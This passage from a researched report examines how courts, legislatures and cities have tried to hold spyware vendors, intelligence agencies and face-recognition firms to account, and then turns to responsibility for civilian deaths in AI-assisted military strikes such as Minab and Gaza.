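A supplier in another country can be just as hard to punish. The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, spyware that can read a phone's messages and turn on its microphone and camera. In 2019 NSO used WhatsApp's servers to target about 1,400 people, and WhatsApp sued it in California that year. NSO first claimed immunity because its customers were foreign governments. American courts rejected the claim, but it helped delay the trial until 2025.

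The jury awarded WhatsApp 444,719 dollars for its costs and 167,254,000 dollars in punitive damages. In October 2025 Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive damages to 4,002,471 dollars, exactly nine times the award for costs, according to MLex's *US judge issues permanent injunction against NSO, cuts damages in spyware case* (2025). Chapman's *US court bars NSO Group from installing spyware on WhatsApp* (2025) reports that she ruled NSO's behaviour fell short of the "particularly egregious" standard needed for the jury's figure. The reduced total goes to WhatsApp, not to the people targeted, and amounts to less than 3,200 dollars for each of them.

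Hamilton also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, which could matter much more than the money. NSO had argued that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025). When WhatsApp's lawyers asked NSO's head of research whether the company was still working to get round WhatsApp's security, he answered, "this is our business". NSO has appealed against the order.

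In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, saying it had caught new attempts to trick users into clicking on malicious links, according to *Fighting Spyware* (2026) by Meta, WhatsApp's owner. Hamilton refused in October. WhatsApp had relied on a statement by one of its engineers about 23 suspicious accounts, but had withheld details of how he linked them to NSO because spyware makers could learn from those details. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that she decided this was not "clear and convincing evidence". Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 over similar fears of disclosure. A spyware company can therefore benefit from its opponent's need for secrecy, even when that opponent is one of the richest companies in the world.

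The governments that chose the targets were not defendants. Hamilton also kept the targets' names and occupations from the jury, so the trial could not establish whether a customer had used Pegasus against journalists or against suspected terrorists. The court held a supplier responsible for breaking into a company's servers but did not rule on the surveillance itself.

### Predator in Greece

Greek prosecutors also brought sellers of spyware to trial, but not its users. Intellexa's Predator spyware infected Koukakis's phone, and someone tried to infect the phone of the opposition leader Nikos Androulakis with it. When this became public in 2022, the head of the intelligence service, EYP, lost his job. In July 2024 the Supreme Court's prosecutor shelved the case against EYP and sent only four private individuals to trial, on misdemeanour charges, according to Maltezou and Souliotis.

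On 26 February 2026 an Athens court convicted all four, including Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian. It sentenced each to 126 years and eight months, the sum of the penalties for every target. Greek law caps the time to serve at eight years because the charges were misdemeanours, as EDRi's *Predatorgate* explains, and the court suspended that term pending an appeal. Dnews' *Greek Supreme Court Decision Complicates Predator Defendants' Position Ahead of Appeal* gives the appeal date as 11 December 2026. Eight victims have also sued Intellexa and people they link to it for one million euros each, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026).

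The convictions did not establish who ordered the surveillance. Dilian says his company sold Predator only to state agencies. The government denies that Greek authorities used it. Dnews' *Mitsotakis Sidesteps Predator Spyware Question* reports that Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis did not answer directly when a journalist asked him to rule out that any Greek authority had bought it. The trial court ordered further investigation into who benefited from the spying, but in April 2026 the Supreme Court's prosecutor, Konstantinos Tzavellas, refused to reopen the file.

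Koukakis's lawyers say Tzavellas signed orders to intercept the journalist's calls in 2020, when he was the prosecutor overseeing EYP. If so, he was deciding whether to investigate events he had taken part in. Koukakis has taken this complaint to the European Court of Human Rights, according to Dnews' *Greek Predator Spyware Case Moves to European Human-Rights Court*. According to Dnews' *Latest Predator Ruling Renews Questions About Greece's Judicial Independence*, a later prosecutor also declined to reopen the investigation and refused to question Dilian as a witness because Dilian could face charges himself. That may be a correct reading of Greek procedure, but it means the person most likely to know who the customer was does not have to identify them.

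Poland has gone further than Greece in pursuing officials, after voters removed the government that used Pegasus. Prosecutors say Polish services used it to monitor 578 people between 2017 and 2022. On 1 December 2026 they announced charges against nine people, according to *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026). Tusk, who was a target, claimed that NSO had full access to what the spyware collected, which NSO has long denied. Prosecutors have said that NSO was technically able to see the data, but have not said publicly that it did. The charges still have to be proven in court, and Tusk's party gains politically from accusing its predecessors. Still, the difference from Greece suggests that a change of government can do more than a spyware scandal to get officials investigated.

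### Are secrecy and internal audits enough?

Governments reply that surveillance only works if its targets don't know about it, and that internal auditors can check it without alerting those targets. According to Antena 3's *Donald Tusk spune că israelienii din spatele programului spion „Pegasus" au avut* (2026), Michał Woś, a former Polish deputy justice minister who authorised funding for Pegasus, says that courts approved every use and that the scandal destroyed the services' operational capabilities. The concern about exposure is real, and WhatsApp made much the same argument when it refused to reveal how it detects NSO's spyware.

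There is good reason to keep live operations and technical methods from the public, but much weaker reason to keep them from a judge or to hide an operation forever. American law normally requires investigators to notify the target of a criminal wiretap within 90 days after it ends, unless a judge allows a delay. Officials can also claim secrecy to avoid embarrassment. The Supreme Court established the modern state-secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the Air Force refused to give three widows a report on the crash that had killed their husbands. The justices accepted the secrecy claim without reading the report. When the report became public around 2000, it described poor maintenance of the aircraft, and critics found no military secret in it.

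Internal audits can find abuses. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that three of the department's agencies had broken privacy rules when they used purchased location data. But inspectors general can only recommend changes, and the president can fire them, as Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025. Detroit's audit seems a better model. The police carried it out themselves, but the settlement specified which cases they had to examine and required them to report unsupported arrests to prosecutors.

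The United States also has the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-seat body that is meant to be independent and whose members can read classified files. In 2014 the board reported that it had found no case in which the bulk collection of Americans' phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Its report suggests that outsiders can test an agency's claims about a secret programme without exposing its operations.

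In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it with one member when it needs three to make decisions. A federal judge ruled that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court let them stand while the case continued. At the start of 2026 the board still had too few members to act. Its staff can write reports, but the board cannot vote to start an inquiry. The president must nominate any new members, who would investigate his own agencies.

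## Have expiry dates, court rulings and bans undone surveillance powers?

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews surveillance under Section 702. While the board had too few members to act, the law's expiry date was one of the few outside checks left. That date passed in June 2026 without a renewal, but the collection continued. Opponents of surveillance powers have also tried to challenge them in court, persuade cities to ban them, force companies to delete their data and get lawmakers to prohibit the practices, and some of these methods worked much better than others.

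### How Section 702 came about

In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated abuses by American intelligence agencies. It found that the National Security Agency (NSA) had for decades received copies of millions of private telegrams from three telegraph companies. Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which President Carter signed on 25 October 1978, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Litigation* (2023). The Act created a secret court. To spy on someone inside the United States, the government generally had to show this court probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent.

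After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush had the NSA collect some communications without seeking court approval. The New York Times revealed this in 2005. Congress then legalised much of the practice, temporarily in 2007 and through Section 702 in 2008, and protected the phone companies from lawsuits over their earlier help.

Under Section 702, agencies pick the phone numbers and email addresses of foreigners abroad and order American companies to hand over those foreigners' communications. The court approves the rules once a year but not the individual targets. When a target writes to an American, the exchange enters the database, and the FBI can search for that American's messages without a warrant.

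### An expiry date that worked

Edward Snowden's documents revealed another programme in June 2013. As the ACLU recounts, the court had secretly ordered a Verizon subsidiary, under Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001, to hand over Americans' call records in bulk. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 did not allow this. The section was about to expire, and in June Congress replaced bulk collection with a narrower system, in which phone companies kept the records and the NSA could ask for those of a target and of people up to two contacts away.

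Even the NSA's narrower system collected 534 million call records in 2017, from only 40 targets. In 2018 the agency found that companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. It deleted everything it had collected under the narrower system and stopped using that system in 2019. The legal authority for the system expired in March 2020, and Congress has not restored it.

This is close to a reversal in practice, since the collection stopped and the NSA erased the newer records. But the programme was easy to give up. The oversight board found that it had cost about 100 million dollars in four years and led to one significant investigation. By contrast, the government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702.

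### What earlier renewals did

Congress has given Section 702 a new expiry date at every renewal, and most changes to the law have come at renewals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. These changes have both restricted and expanded the surveillance power. In 2024 Congress put into law the FBI's internal rules for approving searches about Americans, after the surveillance court had counted more than 278,000 improper searches. These included searches for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign, according to Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*. The same renewal greatly widened the range of companies that the government can compel to help, as Goitein (2026), a privacy advocate at the Brennan Center, told the Senate.

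Expiry dates have made Congress debate Section 702 regularly and have probably led to better rules, but they haven't stopped the programme from growing. The government reported about 89,000 targets in 2013 and 349,823 in 2025.

### How the law lapsed

The 2024 renewal ran until 20 April 2026. Two votes to extend the law had failed by 24 April, according to headlines in KVCR's *Tagged* (2026). Congress passed short extensions, the last of which ended on 12 June. Reformers in both parties wanted the FBI to get a warrant before searching for an American's messages. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal without that requirement.

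By early June, Congress seemed to be moving towards a compromise with moderate reforms but no warrant rule. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte was a housing regulator known for using his post against the president's perceived enemies. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that even Democrats who support Section 702 refused to renew it while he was due to take charge.

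On 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against moving to a final vote. Seven Republicans joined the Democrats, and a key objection among them was the lack of a warrant requirement, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218, with 19 Republicans voting against it and seven Democrats for it, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). If those 19 Republicans had voted in favour, the extension would have had a majority of 217 to 199. The lapse therefore depended on the disputes over both privacy and Pulte's appointment. Without the appointment, Congress would probably have renewed the law.

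According to Sledge (2026), in *Senate Democrats Aren’t Happy About Trump’s Spy Law Ultimatum*, Senate Democrats thought they were back on track to renew the surveillance law later in June, until Trump paused the nomination of Jay Clayton as Pulte's permanent replacement. By the time the Senate confirmed Clayton on 28 July, renewing the law was no longer urgent.

### Why collection continued

Under the law's transition clause, court orders and instructions to companies stay in force until their own expiry dates, even if the law lapses. The surveillance court had approved another year of collection on 17 March, about five weeks before the law was first due to expire. The agencies therefore still had about nine months of authority when the June deadline passed without a renewal. Companies must still hand over data or risk fines of $250,000 a day.

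Some members of Congress doubted that this would work. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that no court had tested it. That is true of Section 702, but the surveillance court considered a similar clause in 2008, after the temporary law of 2007 expired, and held that existing instructions to companies remained valid. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) describes this precedent and adds that the clause preserves the companies' protection from lawsuits.

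Cellphone companies kept cooperating after the surveillance law lapsed, which seems to be partly why the urgency to renew it faded, according to the Washington Examiner's *Cellphone companies still collecting surveillance data on foreign threats despite FISA lapse*. A House Republican told the newspaper that the continued collection made the law very difficult to renew in the long term. In November, Clayton testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* in the newsletter Banner and Backbone, which cites The Intercept.

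Before the lapse, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that losing these powers would "significantly impair U.S. security", in a statement quoted in the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse*. The months since June don't test his warning, because the agencies still have the powers.

After 17 March 2027, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Covering as many targets as in 2025 would take almost a thousand applications a day, and many of those targets would not qualify, so there would be much less surveillance.

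The government may have ways to avoid it, though. Two Republican committee chairmen have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Goitein also says applying for new certifications would extend the current ones until the court ruled. It isn't clear that this would work without a new law, and the Congressional Research Service says surveillance under Section 702 must end once the court's authorisation expires.

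### A ruling the public has not seen

According to Wired, the court's March decision also objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons and records that the law requires. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* summarises this and other reporting on the decision, which remains secret.

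A filter can let agents avoid the rules on searches for a particular American. For example, an agent might open the messages of a foreign target who writes to 200 people, then pick one American from a list of those people. The software shows only the messages between the target and that American. The agent sees much the same messages as a search for the American's name would show, without typing the name into a search box. The court reportedly decided that using the filter this way counts as a search for that American. It ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters but let collection continue for another year. The Justice Department reportedly appealed.

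This makes the official statistics hard to interpret. The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A government fact sheet from March gave the FBI a compliance rate of 98.9 per cent. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* explains that agencies did not log the filtered searches as searches, so auditors could not check them and the yearly count left them out. The drop since 2022 may be mostly real, since the rules did become stricter, but outsiders can't tell how much came from agents using filters instead.

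The government had to publish the ruling, or a summary of its legal conclusions, by 13 September, but did neither. In October the Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff accused the administration of hiding the ruling to make renewal easier. In 2025 the FBI had also closed an office that monitored Section 702 abuses, according to Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026). An expiry date is supposed to make legislators decide again when they know more, but here most of them would have to decide without the most important recent evidence.

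### The defence bill

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. Supporters of Section 702 therefore tried to renew it before then by adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said attaching it to a larger bill was the only way to renew it in 2026. Himes urged Republicans to act before January because the next Congress would pass a "very different" version.

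A member who wanted a warrant rule would then have to accept the renewal or vote against the whole defence bill. More than two dozen groups objected to this in a letter on 12 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*, they also argued that AI makes it cheaper to analyse Americans' data on a large scale, and asked Congress to stop agencies from buying data to avoid needing a warrant. Congress had used a defence bill to extend Section 702 briefly in 2023.

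The attempt was still undecided on 18 November, the date of the latest congressional news in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, which was published on 4 December. Neither chamber had included a renewal in its original defence bill, and negotiators had not yet released the combined text. The intelligence chiefs had asked Congress to act by 9 December, according to Locke Step.

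The lapse has so far been only a partial formal reversal, because Congress's authorisation has ended but the court's continues. The equipment still runs, and the lapse doesn't require anyone to delete anything. But members of Congress let the deadline pass without the disaster they had been warned about, which weakened the government's bargaining position and gave the warrant rule a better chance of passing. An expiry date would be stronger if it also ended the court's certifications, though legislators who feared an immediate gap in intelligence might then be more willing to renew the law unchanged.

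### When courts strike down a power

A court can find surveillance unlawful without changing much. A federal judge in Brooklyn ruled that the FBI had violated the Constitution by searching Section 702 data for one US resident's messages without a warrant, but she let prosecutors keep the evidence.

The European Union's 2006 data-retention directive required member states to make phone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive in April 2014, partly because it covered practically everyone, including people with no connection to crime.

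The national laws that carried out the directive did not end automatically. In Sweden, the telecoms company Tele2 stopped keeping the records and said it would delete those it had, but the regulator ordered it to start again. Britain rushed a replacement law through Parliament in July 2014. In December 2016 the Court of Justice ruled on both countries' laws, holding that EU law forbids states from requiring the retention of everyone's records to fight crime.

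In 2020 the court allowed an exception for serious threats to national security, as long as the retention was limited in time. France's highest administrative court relied on this exception in 2021 to preserve general data retention. The French government can renew its one-year retention order by itself and has done so repeatedly, so the emergency measure isn't very different from a permanent one.

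In Germany, the rulings also stopped the practice. A new data retention duty was due to begin in July 2017, but a German court found that it conflicted with EU law, and days before the start date the regulator announced that it would not enforce the duty. Companies therefore never had to build the required data stores. In France and Britain, companies already had such stores, and police were used to requesting records from them.

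### City bans

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using face recognition. The ban could not apply to other police forces. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies to run face searches at least five times since the ban, though none produced a match. A police force with its own software could run far more searches, so the ban probably reduced use. In March 2024 the city's voters loosened the wider surveillance rules by letting police try new technology for up to a year before seeking approval.

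New Orleans banned face recognition in December 2020 but allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022, with rules on approval and reporting. In May 2025 the Washington Post revealed that the police had gone much further for about two years. Project NOLA, a private non-profit, ran live face recognition on more than 200 cameras and sent alerts to officers' phones when it detected someone on a watch list. The council's rules had not stopped this because the city did not own the system. The police superintendent had paused the alerts in April, the month before the Post's report.

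Both bans left a gap because they restricted what the city did more tightly than what it could receive from others. A better ban would also cover results that others produce. The council would still have to find out when the city received such results, and in New Orleans it took journalists to reveal the practice.

### Cities that dropped Flock

Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing cars and software that reads their number plates. Police can search records that other departments share, so a camera bought to find stolen cars in one town can help an officer in another state follow a driver. Many residents objected when they learned that federal immigration authorities were getting access to the data.

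Several cities have stopped using Flock's cameras. Austin, Texas, let its contract expire in June 2025. Evanston, Illinois, cancelled its contract in August 2025 after a state audit found that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data. Flock removed most of the cameras, then put them back without permission. The city sent a legal demand for their removal and covered them in the meantime. Santa Cruz, California, ended its contract in January 2026. Mountain View, California, switched its cameras off in February 2026 after learning that outside agencies had searched its data without permission.

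These decisions affected more layers of the system than most face-recognition bans, because the cities got rid of the cameras or switched them off. Flock also normally deletes its records after 30 days, so most of a city's data disappear soon after the cameras stop, except for copies officers have saved. Routine deletion is more dependable than an order to erase years of data when a program ends.

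However, a driver from Evanston can still pass Flock cameras in the next town. If a suburb with 18 cameras leaves a regional network of 1,000, the remaining cameras cover almost as many journeys as before. Residents gain privacy on local trips, but much less on longer ones.

### Two companies with face databases

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires private companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face. It lets people sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a deliberate or reckless one, without having to prove that they lost money. Facebook began using face recognition in 2010 to suggest whom to tag in photographs. If a court had found Facebook liable to a million people, it would have owed them at least $1 billion.

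Facebook paid 650 million dollars to settle a case that Illinois users had started in 2015. In November 2021 it announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the face templates (the sets of numbers that the software compares) of more than a billion people worldwide. The company cited public concern and uncertain regulation, so the lawsuit was probably one of several causes.

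Facebook deleted the templates but kept the photographs and the recognition software, so it could have made new templates. Its owner, Meta, began testing face recognition again in 2024, to detect advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces and to help users recover accounts. These uses are much narrower than identifying everyone in a photograph.

Clearview AI has been much harder to control. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it a total of 90.5 million euros between 2022 and 2024, and ordered it to stop collecting or processing the faces of people in their countries. Clearview says EU law does not apply to it, and the authorities have had little to seize because it has no office in the EU. Its collection held more than 20 billion images in 2022 and had more than tripled by the time Argentina bought access in 2025.

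Clearview would also find it difficult to obey these orders without deleting far more than they require. A photograph does not show a person's nationality or where they live, so the company can't remove just the people in France. To exclude one person permanently, it has to keep a template of that person's face to recognise new pictures of them. The only reliable way to comply would be to delete the whole database and stop collecting photographs from the web.

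The Illinois law had more effect, because Clearview is an American company. In 2022 it settled a case brought by the ACLU and agreed to stop selling its face database to most private companies in the United States. It could still sell to police, except in Illinois for five years. In a separate settlement, approved in 2025, the people whose faces it had collected received a claim to 23 per cent of the company's value instead of cash, so they gain if the database makes Clearview more valuable.

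### The EU's ban on live face recognition

The EU's AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI since February 2025. One ban covers the police use of live face recognition in public places. It has three exceptions:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

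A member state has to pass its own law before its police can use an exception. The police then need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an urgent case they can start first and apply within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the results if approval is refused.

These are meaningful limits, since police can't legally scan a square every day in case a wanted person walks through. However, the ban does not cover searches of recorded footage, for which the Act sets weaker rules. An officer who films a demonstration and identifies the participants that evening may therefore avoid the strictest limits, even though the delay makes little difference to a protester who fears for their job.

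In March 2025, Hungary banned Pride marches and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who took part. Legal experts argued that this would break the EU's AI Act, but that depended partly on whether the searches counted as live. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, and the police said they would not punish participants, probably more because of the crowd's size than because of the Act.

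The Act also excludes systems used only for national security, defence or military purposes. As with data retention in France, this gives a government an incentive to label a programme as national security, although courts can reject the label. Another ban in the Act covers building face databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet. Clearview's business closely fits that description, but authorities would face the same difficulty enforcing the ban against an American company.

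### Which devices worked?

| Device and case | Did use stop? | Were data destroyed? | Where could the practice continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date: call records | Yes, in 2019 | Yes, those collected since 2015 | Other intelligence powers |
| Expiry date: Section 702 | Not by November 2026 | No | Existing court orders |
| Court ruling: data retention | In some countries | Little known deletion | National-security exceptions |
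| City bans on face recognition | Mostly in San Francisco, not in New Orleans | No | Other agencies and private networks |
| Ending Flock contracts | Yes, locally | Mostly, after 30 days | Neighbouring towns |
| Illinois law: Facebook | Yes, for about three years | Templates, not photographs | Narrower uses since 2024 |
| Fines and orders: Clearview | No | No | Police customers outside the EU |
| EU AI Act | Live police use limited | Only when approval is refused | Recorded footage and national security |

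The two largest deletions were by the NSA and Facebook, which could both manage without the data. They are therefore weak evidence of how an agency would respond to an order to destroy its most valuable records. Clearview, whose whole business is its database, has fought to keep it.

A ban also works better when those it covers cannot continue the practice through someone else or on different legal grounds. San Francisco's police could ask another force, and France could change its legal justification from crime to national security, but Facebook had no partner that could keep tagging its users' photographs for it.

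The Illinois law has been the most effective of these measures against companies, because anyone affected can sue without waiting for a regulator, and the possible damages are large enough to worry even a very rich company. But it doesn't apply to state or local government, or to their contractors. A similar law for public agencies would let people sue over an unlawful face search without first proving how it had harmed them. Legislators would have to expose their own governments to those claims, and people would still need a way to find out that a search had happened.

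## Who answers when an AI-assisted strike kills civilians?

People who lose relatives in a foreign air strike rarely have a court to turn to, whereas someone wrongly arrested after a face match can at least sue the police. Bereaved families usually depend on the attacking military to investigate itself. This is the position of families in Minab, a city in southern Iran, where two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran.

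The death tolls vary by source. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The investigative outlet Drop Site News interviewed teachers, parents and first responders and counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). In March the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, cited a reported 168, according to OHCHR's *UN High Commisisoner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026). Iranian officials claimed as many as 180, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), which also quoted a journalist who doubted the official figures because they came only from the regime. The later interviews make a toll of at least 150 hard to dispute.

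### How the school became a target

The fullest account comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. They described small failures that accumulated rather than one disastrous decision.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite pictures show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The main American intelligence database still listed the site as a Guard facility. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database.

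The New York Times reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite pictures that did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 picture. Either the officials' pictures were older than reported or nobody recognised what was in them.

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. The collapse of negotiations with Iran had left only days to assess the targets, according to The New Indian Express (2026). Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System with other possible targets, and the system listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters for American forces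 in the Middle East, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why.

Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders still had to review the target, but they all seem to have trusted the same wrong record. Suppose each of four reviewers has an even chance of noticing that a record is out of date. If they check independently, the error gets past all four about 6 per cent of the time. If they all rely on the database, they amount to little more than one check, and the error may get through half the time.

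The Pentagon once employed people to make a more independent check. After an American drone killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Biden administration built teams that mapped where civilians were and suggested less dangerous ways to attack. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended this programme in 2025. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team shrank from ten to one.

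Nobody from these teams reviewed the school. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory. The officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts. It would have had a good chance of doing so, though, because the school had its own website and was active on social media, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026).

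### What the UN found and Palantir denies

In September a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the investigators rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident. Their finding is compatible with the Pentagon officials' account, because an officer can deliberately target a building while wrongly believing it is military.

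The two accounts differ on what the Americans believed, which matters a great deal in criminal law. The UN investigators concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not checked that intelligence properly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The Pentagon officials mentioned only the site's outdated classification and described reviewers who were confident in it, while the UN investigators said the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

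Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users often come to rely on such tools in ways the contracts don't describe. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame, not AI. No published evidence suggests that Maven chose the school by itself. It isn't publicly known whether Maven displayed any warning or what its users had learned in training about its limits.

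The Pentagon has published none of its findings, though officials said in September that its investigation had been nearly complete for months. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had not started the last phase of its review, according to *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* also cites CNN's report and describes the delayed part as a review of the intelligence. If so, the inquiry may be nearly complete on how Central Command approved the strike but much less complete on why the database was wrong.

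In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report on the school strike until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It had apparently not come out by early November. President Trump at first suggested Iran had hit the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, later testified that the deaths "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The government has not publicly accepted responsibility, announced compensation or named anyone it has disciplined.

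Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven software. It can now look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, which may prevent some errors. But it still can't correct the main database, and the changes give staff who already relied on Maven too much a better reason to rely on it.

### A student killed in Iraq

Even establishing whether an army used AI in a particular strike can be difficult. On 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three American soldiers in Jordan. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a student in western Iraq.

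Later that month Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that image-recognition software had helped find targets for that day's strikes. When journalists later asked about the strike that killed al-Rawi, Central Command said it had no way of knowing whether it had used AI in that strike.

Both answers could be honest. Moore was describing the whole operation, and the army may not have recorded which targets the software had helped to find. But without such records, nobody can investigate whether the software contributed to al-Rawi's death, so accountability fails at its first step, explanation. Gubrud and Altmann propose tamper-proof records of each attack by an autonomous weapon. Such records would be just as useful for decision-support systems if they also showed what the software had suggested and which data it had used.

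### Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed testimony about AI targeting comes from Gaza. For *"Lavender"* (2024), published by the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. They described a system called Lavender that learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Islamic Jihad fighters and scored other people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled those fighters. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise a person's score.

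The officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks. The army had approved it for wide use after a sample check suggested it was right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The officers also said the army allowed strikes that would kill 15 or 20 civilians to reach one junior militant, often at home with his family.

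If the error rate held for the whole list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants, though the army did not attack everyone listed. At 20 seconds per person, one officer could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It said Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that analysts examined each target independently, and that the army had no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The six officers were anonymous, and outsiders can't check their figures. But their accounts largely agreed with one another, and in a 2023 lecture an Israeli intelligence officer had described software that found suspected Hamas members by their similarity to known members.

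Israeli inquiries have led to few punishments. Action on Armed Violence, a British research group, traced 52 cases between October 2023 and June 2025 in which the army said it was investigating, or would investigate, alleged wrongdoing in Gaza and the West Bank. Only one had led to a prison sentence. In 46 (88 per cent), the army had found no fault or announced no outcome. The cases include abuse of prisoners and shootings by soldiers as well as air strikes, so the figures cover the army's inquiries in general rather than inquiries into Lavender.

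### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that nobody may be to blame for certain deaths, however good the inquiry. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, in a paper about machines that learn. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour well enough.
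2. A machine that keeps learning follows rules that it picks up in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do.
3. Therefore, for some of the things it does, neither the maker nor the operator is responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied this problem to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asked who could be responsible. Blaming the programmers seems unfair if they warned the army that the machine might behave unexpectedly. Blaming the commander also seems unfair, because the more autonomous the weapon is, the less the commander's orders determine what it attacks. Blaming the machine makes no sense because it can't suffer, so nobody can punish it.

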